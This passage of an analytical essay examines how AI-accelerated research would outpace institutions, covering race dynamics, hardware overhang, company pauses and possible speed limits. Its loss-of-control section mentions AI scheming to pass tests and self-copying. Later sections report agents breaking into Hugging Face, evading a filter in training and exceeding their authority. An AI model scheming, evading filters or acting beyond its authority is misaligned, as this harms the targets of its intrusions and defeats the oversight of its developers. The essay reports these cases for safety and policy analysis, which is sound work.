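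The table shows how much technology would change during some familiar procedures if it advanced at ten times the usual pace. The length of the court case is only an example.

| Procedure | Time it takes | Technological change in that time, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice before the US drug regulator's advisers meet | 15 days | 5 months |
| A court case with appeals | 3 years | 30 years |
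| A US presidential term | 4 years | 40 years |
| From the first atomic test to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years | 230 years |

Governments also learn by trial and error. They see some harm, pass a law, find out what is wrong with it and amend it. If each attempt takes two years, the technology has made 20 years' worth of progress by the time the amendment comes, and the amendment may deal with a problem that no longer matters.

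Some of these delays are only a matter of habit. If they are frightened enough, parliaments can pass a law in days, and AI advisers could prepare in an hour what now takes officials a month. Faster minds could also have more time to think. A negotiator running at 50x would experience Kennedy's 20 minutes as nearly 17 hours. But voters, judges and generals would still think at ordinary speed, and they would have to trust a decision they had no time to examine. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that a fast century would bring special difficulties that people could prepare for, not that it would turn out worse than a slow one.

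### Weapons that outrun defences

Faster research could produce diseases that spread more easily than natural ones and kill nearly everyone they infect. It could also produce very small armed drones. Eight billion drones the size of a large beetle, one for each person on Earth, would take up about 256,000 cubic metres, roughly the volume of one large aircraft hangar. An arsenal that small would be easy to hide, though its size doesn't show that the drones could find their targets. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that building a swarm of drones now costs much less than protecting against one.

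Research into defences would speed up too, but defences often take longer to put in place than weapons. Suppose a new weapon and the defence against it each take ten years to design. The weapon then takes a month to build, while the defence takes three years to install in every city, so the world is exposed for 35 months. If design goes ten times faster, both designs are ready after one year, but the world is still exposed for 35 months. In that time, weapon designers can now do work that would previously have taken about 29 years, so several more weapons may appear before the first defence is in place.

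Defences can be dangerous too. If a country were about to complete a missile shield that worked, it would soon be able to launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the shield was ready. A slow programme gives them years to negotiate or build their own shields, while a fast one might give them only months.

### Power that nobody can take back

Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. An army of drones and robots that obeyed one person would remove that check. An elected leader could use such an army to stay in office, and a hostile state or a company insider might take control of it through a hidden instruction in its software. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company with the most advanced factories might build its own army.

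Rapid growth would also make small leads matter more. At ten times the usual pace, a rival six months behind lacks what would normally be five years of technological progress. If two economies follow the same path a year apart and both double every year, the leader stays twice as large as its rival. If growth keeps accelerating, that ratio rises. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²) and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as its rival at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2.

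Those numbers only illustrate the effect, since nobody expects growth to follow that formula. The argument also depends on the rival being unable to copy or steal what the leader knows. AI companies have often closed such gaps within months, although a leader with more factories and power stations would be harder to catch than one with better software.

### Choices that would not wear off

Hasty decisions do less harm if people can reverse them later, but some new technology could make them harder to reverse. A government could save a copy of an AI system that was perfectly loyal to it and staff every office with fresh copies for centuries. Two countries could program their automated armies to enforce a treaty for ever, even if both came to regret it. Better lie detectors and surveillance would help a regime find its opponents before they organised.

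The same inventions have good uses. Surveillance could catch someone preparing a biological attack, and a treaty that nobody can break might persuade rivals to disarm. Much depends on who gets the tools first and how long people have had to think about them.

It is unclear how long any of this would last. A saved copy keeps the same instructions, but it would have to apply them to circumstances its makers never imagined and might not do what they wanted. Wars and accidents could also destroy the machines. But a regime that resulted from a bad decision its founders made in a single week would be a serious loss even if it lasted only 500 years.

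### AI systems that people can't control

A scheming AI system might behave well during testing because it expected to have more freedom later. Unlike a faulty car, an AI system that had copied itself onto other computers might be impossible to recall. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which about half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from loss of control.

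Rapid progress would leave less time to respond to a warning. If a new generation of AI takes two years to build, researchers who see something worrying in one generation have two years to understand it before the next arrives. If it takes two months, the next generation may arrive before they agree on whether the fault is real.

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how long people need to respond. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 actions, about one every 20 seconds, most of which achieved nothing. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

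Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. It did not yet know whose agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. While investigating separately, OpenAI had found some Hugging Face passwords and keys, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

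The agents therefore acted for about four days, and people needed another seven to find out where they came from. This is a single case, and the defenders stopped the attack much faster than they traced it. Faster analysts might not have traced it much sooner, since each company held part of the evidence and they found the answer when they talked to each other.

### Why late emulations would be more disruptive

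How sudden a change is depends partly on how much computing power is available when it begins. Suppose somebody works out how to emulate a brain when one emulation needs 20,000 chips. A company with ten million chips could run 500 emulated people, which would barely affect the economy. If the breakthrough came only after chips had become a thousand times better, the same number of chips could run 500,000 people at once, or fewer people at much higher speeds.

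Researchers call the unused capacity a hardware overhang. Sandberg (2010) describes it in *Why early singularities are softer*, in an argument he developed with Carl Shulman. If hardware is what holds a technology back, the first version will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and its use can grow only as fast as hardware improves. If the missing piece is an idea, hardware keeps improving until someone has it, and the effects are then large right away. By then, many people may have stopped expecting the technology. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to defend the view that human-level AI will arrive late but gradually.

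Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, similarly conclude that it would be safer for emulations to come sooner, because slower computers would make their effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that there are more emulations at the start.

In his *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate the order in which the requirements for brain emulation would be met. These are enough computing power, a way to scan a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He drew a date for each from a range of guesses, repeated this 100,000 times, and noted which came last each time.

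| What arrives last | Share of scenarios | Share with older data on computer prices | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Emulated animals give plenty of warning, and the first human emulations are few and expensive |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A breakthrough may come suddenly, with enough hardware for many emulations or very fast ones |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Many emulations may be copies of a few scanned people |

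When computing power arrives last, $1 million buys at most one emulation at human speed. In the other cases it can buy hundreds, and in extreme scenarios billions. Sandberg warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses, and the two columns of percentages show how much they change with one set of data. The link between the order of arrival and the amount of warning is more secure. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that Bostrom makes the same point.

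Emulations would probably now arrive with a large hardware overhang, because AI companies are already building enormous numbers of chips for other purposes. The early, gradual arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg preferred looks unlikely.

AI only partly fits the 2010 argument. Its developers have needed more and more hardware, as they would if hardware were the limit. But Sandberg expected little spare capacity to run copies of the first human-level system, while Eth and Davidson expect enough for hundreds of thousands. So even if hardware has held a technology back, many copies of it could run as soon as it arrives.

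Computer security matters because an emulation is a file. A thief could copy one to get a skilled worker without that worker's consent, and could run thousands of them by taking over a data centre. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be fairly safe if owners could keep control of their computers. If computing time were easy to steal, whoever was best at breaking into computers could gain a workforce or an army very quickly, and governments would have reason to attack one another's machines first.

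Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open research, in which scientists publish their methods, would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if they couldn't. They lean towards openness because they tentatively think good security is possible. Cautious researchers could publish their early work on animals and put off the decision about human emulations until they knew more.

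### Is waiting dangerous too?

Speed could also reduce some risks, because the world is already exposed to dangers while it waits. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while large arsenals exist. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as building the first AI systems more capable than people, however long the world waits before making it. Bostrom compares a step risk to a minefield, where running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

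He then imagines a lever that speeds up all large-scale development, including technology, the economy and institutions, while daily life continues at its usual pace. Pulling it reduces state risk by shortening the time spent in a vulnerable condition. Its effect on step risk depends on whether people would be better prepared if the transition came later.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two can balance. Let h be the yearly chance of a catastrophe while the world waits, T the number of years before the transition, and s the step risk:

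total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T × (1 − s)

Suppose h is 0.1 per cent. On the slow route, people prepare for a century and reduce the step risk to 5 per cent. On the fast route, they have only ten years to prepare, and the step risk is 12 per cent.

| | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| Years of waiting | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of a catastrophe during the wait | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Step risk | 5% | 12% |
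| Total risk | 14.0% | 12.9% |

The fast route is slightly safer, even though its step risk is more than twice as high. The slow route becomes safer if the fast route's step risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on h, the yearly hazard. If h were 0.01 per cent, the fast route would be safer only with a step risk below about 6 per cent. If h were 1 per cent, the fast route would be safer with any step risk up to about 62 per cent, because a century of waiting would probably end in catastrophe.

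The risk of extinction from natural disasters is too low to justify much hurry. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards had a 0.01 per cent chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in ten trillion. Any large extinction risk that builds up over time must therefore come from things people have made.

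Research also produces new hazards, which complicates the case for speed. Suppose the danger depends on the number of inventions rather than the number of years. A decade with a century's worth of inventions would then be about ten times as dangerous per year as an ordinary decade. With h at 1 per cent a year for those ten years, the chance of a catastrophe during the wait is 9.6 per cent, about the same as on the slow route. The shorter wait then does nothing to offset a higher step risk, so the fast route is safer only if its step risk is below 5 per cent.

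MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years during a technology explosion. If they are right, the example understates the risk of the fast route by keeping the hazard constant. The example also assumes that the hazard disappears after the transition. Very capable AI might help prevent wars and epidemics, but if the old weapons remained and new ones were added, the world would still be vulnerable.

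Bostrom's lever also speeds up institutions, but they would probably change more slowly than AI. A real speed-up would therefore do less to prepare the world than the lever would, and the two step risks could be further apart than 5 and 12 per cent.

### Which inventions should come first?

Running minds faster leaves the order of inventions unchanged. People may be able to do better by changing the order, so that a vaccine arrives before the disease it prevents, or a reliable way to check an AI system arrives before the system itself. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones.

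Faster research can reduce risk most easily when it produces protections that don't also help attackers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest fitting buildings with far-ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, stockpiling better protective equipment, and building systems to detect new diseases. Someone designing a biological weapon would learn little from any of these. But research on how a virus spreads may help attackers as well as vaccine makers.

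Favouring protective work over dangerous work is harder when both need the same general tool. Anyone who learns to run a vaccine researcher at 50x can also run a weapons designer at 50x, so whether faster minds favour protection depends on how people use them. Much emulation research has the same problem. Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that emulated brains might teach people how minds work and so speed up AI. He thought this could help if AI was held back by a lack of ideas, since it would then arrive with a smaller overhang. But funding one technology could also bring forward the other.

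A company can still change the order by dividing its researchers differently. Suppose it has a fixed number of AI researchers and raises the share working on safety from 10 to 50 per cent. With λ at 0.4, safety research goes 1.9 times faster, while the company's other research slows by only 21 per cent, because crowded teams lose little speed when some members leave. Doubling every researcher's speed would not change the balance between the two.

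Moving researchers from making AI more capable to making it safe works only if safety research can use the extra people. Some tests of AI behaviour can't be run until the more capable system exists, so adding researchers can't produce their results sooner. Rivals may also keep all their researchers on making AI more capable, in which case the company that shifts its researchers slows its own progress more than it slows AI progress overall.

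Some tools might speed up institutions themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that negotiate for two countries, see each side's secrets, and then forget everything except the agreement. This could speed up treaties, which are slow partly because neither side dares to reveal what it would accept. Both governments would first have to verify that the delegates were loyal and really did forget, which could take years.

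The best protective work to start early is the work that will still be slow after research speeds up. Design can often wait, because fast minds may soon redo it in days. Fitting lamps in millions of buildings, or persuading two rivals to trust a new kind of negotiator, would take years even with a finished design.

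## Would firms buy and build faster minds, and could they hold back?

AI companies already sell the same model at more than one speed and charge extra for the faster versions. Anthropic offers a fast mode for some Claude Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, this mode produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. OpenAI sells a Fast mode with the same top speed and a faster service called Ultrafast.

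### What speed costs today

The price per token is the hourly cost divided by the speed, so if cost rose in proportion to speed, as Hanson expected, a token would cost the same at any speed. The table compares the price per token with that of the standard service for the same model.

| Service | Top speed | Price per token | Cost of an hour's running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.6 | 2.5x | 6x | 15x |
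| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.8 | 2.5x | 2x | 5x |
| OpenAI Codex fast mode, GPT-5.5 | 1.5x | 2.5x | 3.8x |
| OpenAI Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5x | 2x | 5x |
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6.2, to February 2027 | 4.5x | 3x | 13.5x |
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6.2, from March 2027 | 4.5x | 6x | 27x |

Every service costs more than Hanson's rule would predict, but the premium can fall quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the launch price for Opus 4.6 as $150 per million output tokens, against the usual $25. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* reports that Anthropic charged $50 against $25 for the same 2.5x speedup on Opus 4.8. Companies choose these prices, so they are only a rough guide to what speed costs to supply. The premium fell by two-thirds within months, so it probably reflected scarce capacity, or a guess about demand, as much as the hardware.

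OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast at an introductory three times the standard price, rising to six times on 1 March 2027. The speed figure comes from Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* and describes OpenAI's own apps, so developers who buy access directly may see a different speed.

All the speeds are maximums, and they apply to writing rather than to the whole job. The software company WorkOS timed some of OpenAI's paid faster services on one programming task. The median run took 1,052 seconds instead of 1,544, which is 1.47 times as fast. The test was small, with four runs of each kind. Codex's fast mode was 1.42 times as fast, close to the 1.5 times that OpenAI's *Speed* gives.

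OpenAI has also bought hardware specifically for fast generation. TechInformed's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a real-time coding model* reports that it is adding 750 megawatts of computing from the chip company Cerebras in stages through 2028, about three-quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which leaves room for a lot of memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran on these chips at up to 750 tokens a second, which is 14 times the standard speed and around 200 times as fast as a person talks. OpenAI offered this mode to a small group of customers first and said it would admit more as capacity grew, so for now both price and the supply of fast chips limit sales.

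### Which work is worth hurrying?

Suppose a job requires GPT-6.2 Astra to write a million tokens, and the model's standard speed is 100 tokens a second. (That speed is an assumption.) Leaving out the charge for input, and assuming each service reaches its top speed, the choices look like this:

| Service | Price | Time | Price of each hour saved, compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | $24 | up to 8 hours | |
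| Standard | $40 | 2.8 hours | |
| Fast | $80 | 1.1 hours | $24 |
| Ultrafast, to February 2027 | $120 | 37 minutes | $37 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 37 minutes | $93 |

Each of these speeds is worth buying if an engineer who costs $100 an hour has nothing else to do until the job finishes. If nobody is waiting, the background service is the better choice because it saves $16. Most cases fall in between, because an engineer waiting for one job can usually start another.

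For customers who already use the Fast mode, switching to Ultrafast saves another half hour and costs an extra $40 now, or about $81 per hour saved. From March the extra cost will be $160, or about $324 per hour saved. Few programmers cost that much, so after the price rise OpenAI will depend on customers who lose more from a delay than somebody's time.

OpenAI's examples are mostly of that kind. Engineers can use Ultrafast to find the cause of a failure while a system is down, or to spot a suspicious payment before it goes through. A shop can answer a question before the customer gives up. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against using Fast mode for large data-processing jobs that run in the background, partly because they often don't need the speed. Anthropic likewise recommends the standard speed for long tasks its models carry out alone.

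Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, has a longer list of reasons to pay for a fast mind. One is that the mind has to control something physical. Small bodies swing and fall faster than large ones, so an emulation with a small robot body would want quicker reactions than a human brain has. It would gain little from going faster still, because the body couldn't keep up. Another concerns rest. A worker who must not leave a task for long could sleep at high speed, and at 50x a full night takes under ten minutes. (AI systems don't sleep, so this reason applies only to emulations.)

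A negotiator who can think through many more replies than the other side has an advantage, so each side has a reason to buy speed. But if both buy it, they have spent money without getting ahead of each other. The same is true of traders who act on the same news. Demand for speed in such cases could grow very large without making anyone better off.

Hanson also expects people to use faster minds for any project that would otherwise take a large part of the economy's doubling time, and for any project in a race with others. The first reason matters little in an economy that doubles every twenty years but a great deal in AI, where Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, the methods a one-year project started with would be two doublings out of date when it ended.

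This is why the advice to run long, unattended tasks at standard speed may not apply inside an AI company. Even when nobody is watching a research agent, the next stage of a project may depend on its answer. OpenAI says its researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, but can now get through several rounds in a working day with Ultrafast. It gives no measurements, and generating text faster can't shorten a training run. Still, a team that gets through three rounds a day instead of one would finish thirty rounds in two five-day weeks instead of six.

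### What the developers say they are building

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. OpenAI assessed this progress itself, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed somebody to step in.

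In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), Astra is the first publicly available OpenAI model that the company rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI still sold the model, but responded to the rating by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

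These goals concern how much of the research AI can do, and neither includes a speed-up factor. But a company with an automated researcher can choose how fast to run it, and OpenAI already sells its best model at three speeds. Unless the chips are very scarce, it would be odd for a company to choose the slowest speed for a researcher that all its staff are waiting for.

### Racing against one's own judgement

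A company might think that AI research is already moving too fast and still try to make it faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, show how this can happen with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Taking care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of:

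skill − safety

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would be equally bad for everyone.

Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

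Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, d. This raises its chance of winning by d ÷ μ, and a win is worth e × s more to it than a loss. But it had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the result is now less safe by d. The gain and the loss balance when e × s ÷ μ equals 1 ÷ n. In equilibrium, then:

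safety = μ ÷ (n × e), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

With five teams, μ at 2 and e at 1, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. All five teams would do better if they all took full care, because each would then have a 20 per cent chance of winning safely instead of 8 per cent. But if only four took full care, the fifth could cut its safety to 0.7 and raise its chance of winning from 20 to 35 per cent, and its chance of winning safely from 20 to 24.5 per cent. So a team can want everyone to slow down and still have a reason to hurry.

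The danger also depends on what the teams know. If they can all see one another's skill, the team with the most skill can be only as careful as its lead allows:

winner's safety = lead over the second team ÷ e, or 1 if that comes to more than 1

For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing a little less than 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of a safe win to losing. If the leader chooses 0.3, the second team can overtake it only by giving up safety altogether, which would gain it nothing.

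The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows anyone's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both add to the danger here. So does more knowledge, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman themselves found surprising. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble. One that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. (The last two columns can change places if skill matters less. With μ at 1, two teams and e at 0.5, the danger is 56 per cent when teams know only their own skill and 42 per cent when they know everyone's.)

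None of these percentages is a forecast, since nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it after seeing what the others do. Only first place counts, although in practice several AI companies make money at the same time. The only thing that can go wrong is a single disaster at the end, so no team gets a warning.

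### How the companies behaved

The formula for a known lead fits a decision Anthropic made in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In the model, too, a team with a small lead can take only a few safety precautions without falling behind. AI companies publish their test results and sell their models to anyone who wants to examine them, so the case where every team knows the others' skill is probably the closest to their real position.

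Evidence that companies hurry because of a particular rival is harder to interpret. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that OpenAI pushed urgently in December 2025 to answer Google's Gemini 3, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, put less important projects on hold. OpenAI disputed part of this in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. Max Schwarzer, who led part of the model's training, said the company had chosen the release week many months earlier, and a spokesperson added that the "code red" was about ChatGPT as a product. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows that OpenAI took less care.

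Later in 2026, both companies paused some of their work while their rivals carried on, which the model doesn't predict. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI spent two weeks with part of its reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) paused. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had incidents too, and reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

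OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and uses in which they operate tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

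The companies gave something up by pausing, so these pauses are better evidence than a statement of concern. A likely reason for them is that accidents along the way hurt the company that causes them. A developer whose agents break into other companies can expect investigations and lost customers, whatever its rivals do. In the model, adding a penalty for a winner whose AI causes a disaster, equal to the value of a safe win, raises the equilibrium safety level from 0.4 to 0.9. This result assumes five teams, μ at 2, e at 1 and no team knowing any team's skill, including its own.

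That gives some reason for optimism about failures that a company can notice, trace and be blamed for, but much less about harm that would appear years later or affect everyone at once. A company that released its model a month early, for example, would leave the world a month less to prepare but would suffer almost none of the resulting harm itself.

### From pausing to pacing

A pause after an incident also differs from an agreement to go more slowly. The company alone decides what to stop, and it starts again once it thinks it has fixed the fault. It may then have better security but go as fast as before. An agreed limit would apply even when nothing had gone wrong, and would have to hold even for a company that was sure its own systems were safe.

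Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for something closer to the second. It proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic unilaterally committed to letting evaluators in. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a sign that the wish to slow down goes beyond chief executives.

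None of the three men promised that his own company would slow down. In the race model, every team would welcome an agreement that all teams take full care, even a team that planned to break it. The men's support for the idea is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under such an agreement. Their promise about evaluators is worth more because outsiders can see whether the companies keep it.

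Evaluators could also make an agreement easier to check. In the model, however, the leader may take less care if rivals learn exactly how far behind they are, so evaluators have reason to limit what they pass on. They could avoid most of that problem by reporting how a company handles safety without detailing what its newest AI models can do. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in late September provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and concerns internal controls rather than pace.

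Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, doubted that an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example is fair, and OpenAI's shelved release is another. But each company had found a problem in its own model, so neither case is evidence that a company would wait because the world wasn't ready.

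Companies that wanted to agree on a limit could cap the chips used in training, the number of agents doing research, or serial speed, which an evaluator with access to a company's records could check in tokens per second. A company might try to get around a speed limit by running more copies, but the parallelization penalty would make this expensive. At λ = 0.4, replacing a fivefold speed-up takes about 56 times as many researchers. A speed limit would not stop a company from making its models cleverer, and a slow model that needs fewer tokens can finish before a fast one. Competition law is also an obstacle, since many countries restrict agreements between rivals about how much they produce.

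Releases since October show little sign of a slower pace. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by 21 November, less than eight weeks after the news that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the new model's price per token 20 per cent below that of GPT-6 Astra, and reports a higher score on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI compares it with Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only on 1 September. Release dates are an imperfect measure of pace, because a company may have finished most of the training long before, and they don't show how long OpenAI's September pause lasted. But the two companies whose leaders had most clearly called for pacing both released a new version of their best model within three months.

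Faster research would make it harder to stop, even briefly. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and both then speed up tenfold. The second company would need about nine days to catch up to where the leader is now. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's in the summer, would have used up about a sixth of the original lead, but after the speedup it would put the rival ahead. Working out what went wrong would still take two weeks unless the investigation sped up too.

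## Would governments fund, restrain or share the speed-up?

A company that wants to slow down but doesn't trust its rivals could ask a government to slow everybody. About 1,300 employees of AI companies made a similar request in 2026 when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers ask the US government to support international work on ways of pacing AI research, because nobody currently has the technical or legal means to do it across the industry. They don't ask for a slowdown now. They include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, according to Jack Clark's *Import AI 467*, which reprints the full statement.

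Governments also have reasons to want the opposite. Faster research could bring cures, exports and better weapons, and several governments already pay for it.

### Paying for faster science

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme run by the US Department of Energy. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show a first version of its AI platform working on one of them. In December the department announced more than $320 million for the programme.

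The European Commission's October 2025 strategy for AI in science sets aside €600 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, to give scientists access to computing power. It also aims to double the fund's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. China's State Council put science first among the six areas of its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The plan's main targets are for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices, which should reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan gives no figure for how much faster research should go.

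These goals are modest compared with the forecasts. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to become ten times faster. A country could also double its laboratories' output without finishing any single project sooner.

The sums are also small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on AI. Public money could still shorten research timelines if it paid for things that AI companies have little reason to buy. The Genesis order calls for robotic laboratories that AI systems can direct, which might reduce the time spent waiting for experiments that would remain even with faster thinking. Hospital networks that can enrol patients quickly would reduce the waiting in drug trials. Spending the money on more chips would mostly add to what the companies already have.

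### What could a speed limit act on?

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because few companies make them and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity. In Greenblatt's thought experiment, 200,000 AI researchers running at 50x use two million H100s. At full power, those chips would draw 1.4 gigawatts before cooling, which is more than a large nuclear reactor supplies. But a company can use the same chips to serve customers in the morning and do research in the afternoon, and inspectors would need its records to tell which use was which.

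A fixed cap on chips would also become less restrictive as software improved. If efficiency doubles every six months, the same chips do four times as much work after a year. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, as Eth and Davidson think possible, the chips would do about 4,000 times as much. Regulators would then have to lower the cap every few weeks to keep it effective.

A second kind of rule would require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, which Chan and colleagues mention as something lawmakers might consider. By Amdahl's law, this would also limit speed. If people working at their usual pace must do a tenth of the work on the critical path, the research can go at most ten times faster, and if they must do a quarter, at most four times faster.

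Deciding what counts as involvement is difficult. Someone could satisfy a rule about approvals by approving a hundred changes an hour without reading them. A rule about hours spent would be harder to get around. Chan and colleagues think companies could easily start recording researchers' hours, which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, and what their AI systems have permission to do. Counting the times an AI system subverts its controls would take more work, and going back to count the errors reviewers missed would take the most.

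Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets and show how fast automation was advancing, but a government that wanted to enforce a limit would need each company's figures to see which had broken it.

Third, governments could require companies to wait. Suppose each AI model helps build the next, and the law requires a 30-day review before a company may use a new one.

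| Time to build each model | Time with the review | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 210 days | 1.2x |
| 60 days | 90 days | 1.5x |
| 14 days | 44 days | 3.1x |
| 2 days | 32 days | 16x |

A 30-day review of each new model slows research little at today's pace, but more as research speeds up. Nobody has to measure speed or update a threshold, and however fast its researchers think, a company can't put more than about twelve models a year through review. The company could respond by making each model a bigger improvement on the last, which would give reviewers more to examine in the same 30 days.

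A wait before a model's public release slows research only if it begins before the company uses the model itself. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for testing advanced models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed (Fortune, 2026). Under the final version, developers can hand over a model up to 30 days before its public release, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). But Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A developer could therefore spend the 30 days using the model under review to build the next one, and lose no research time.

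### What existing law covers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

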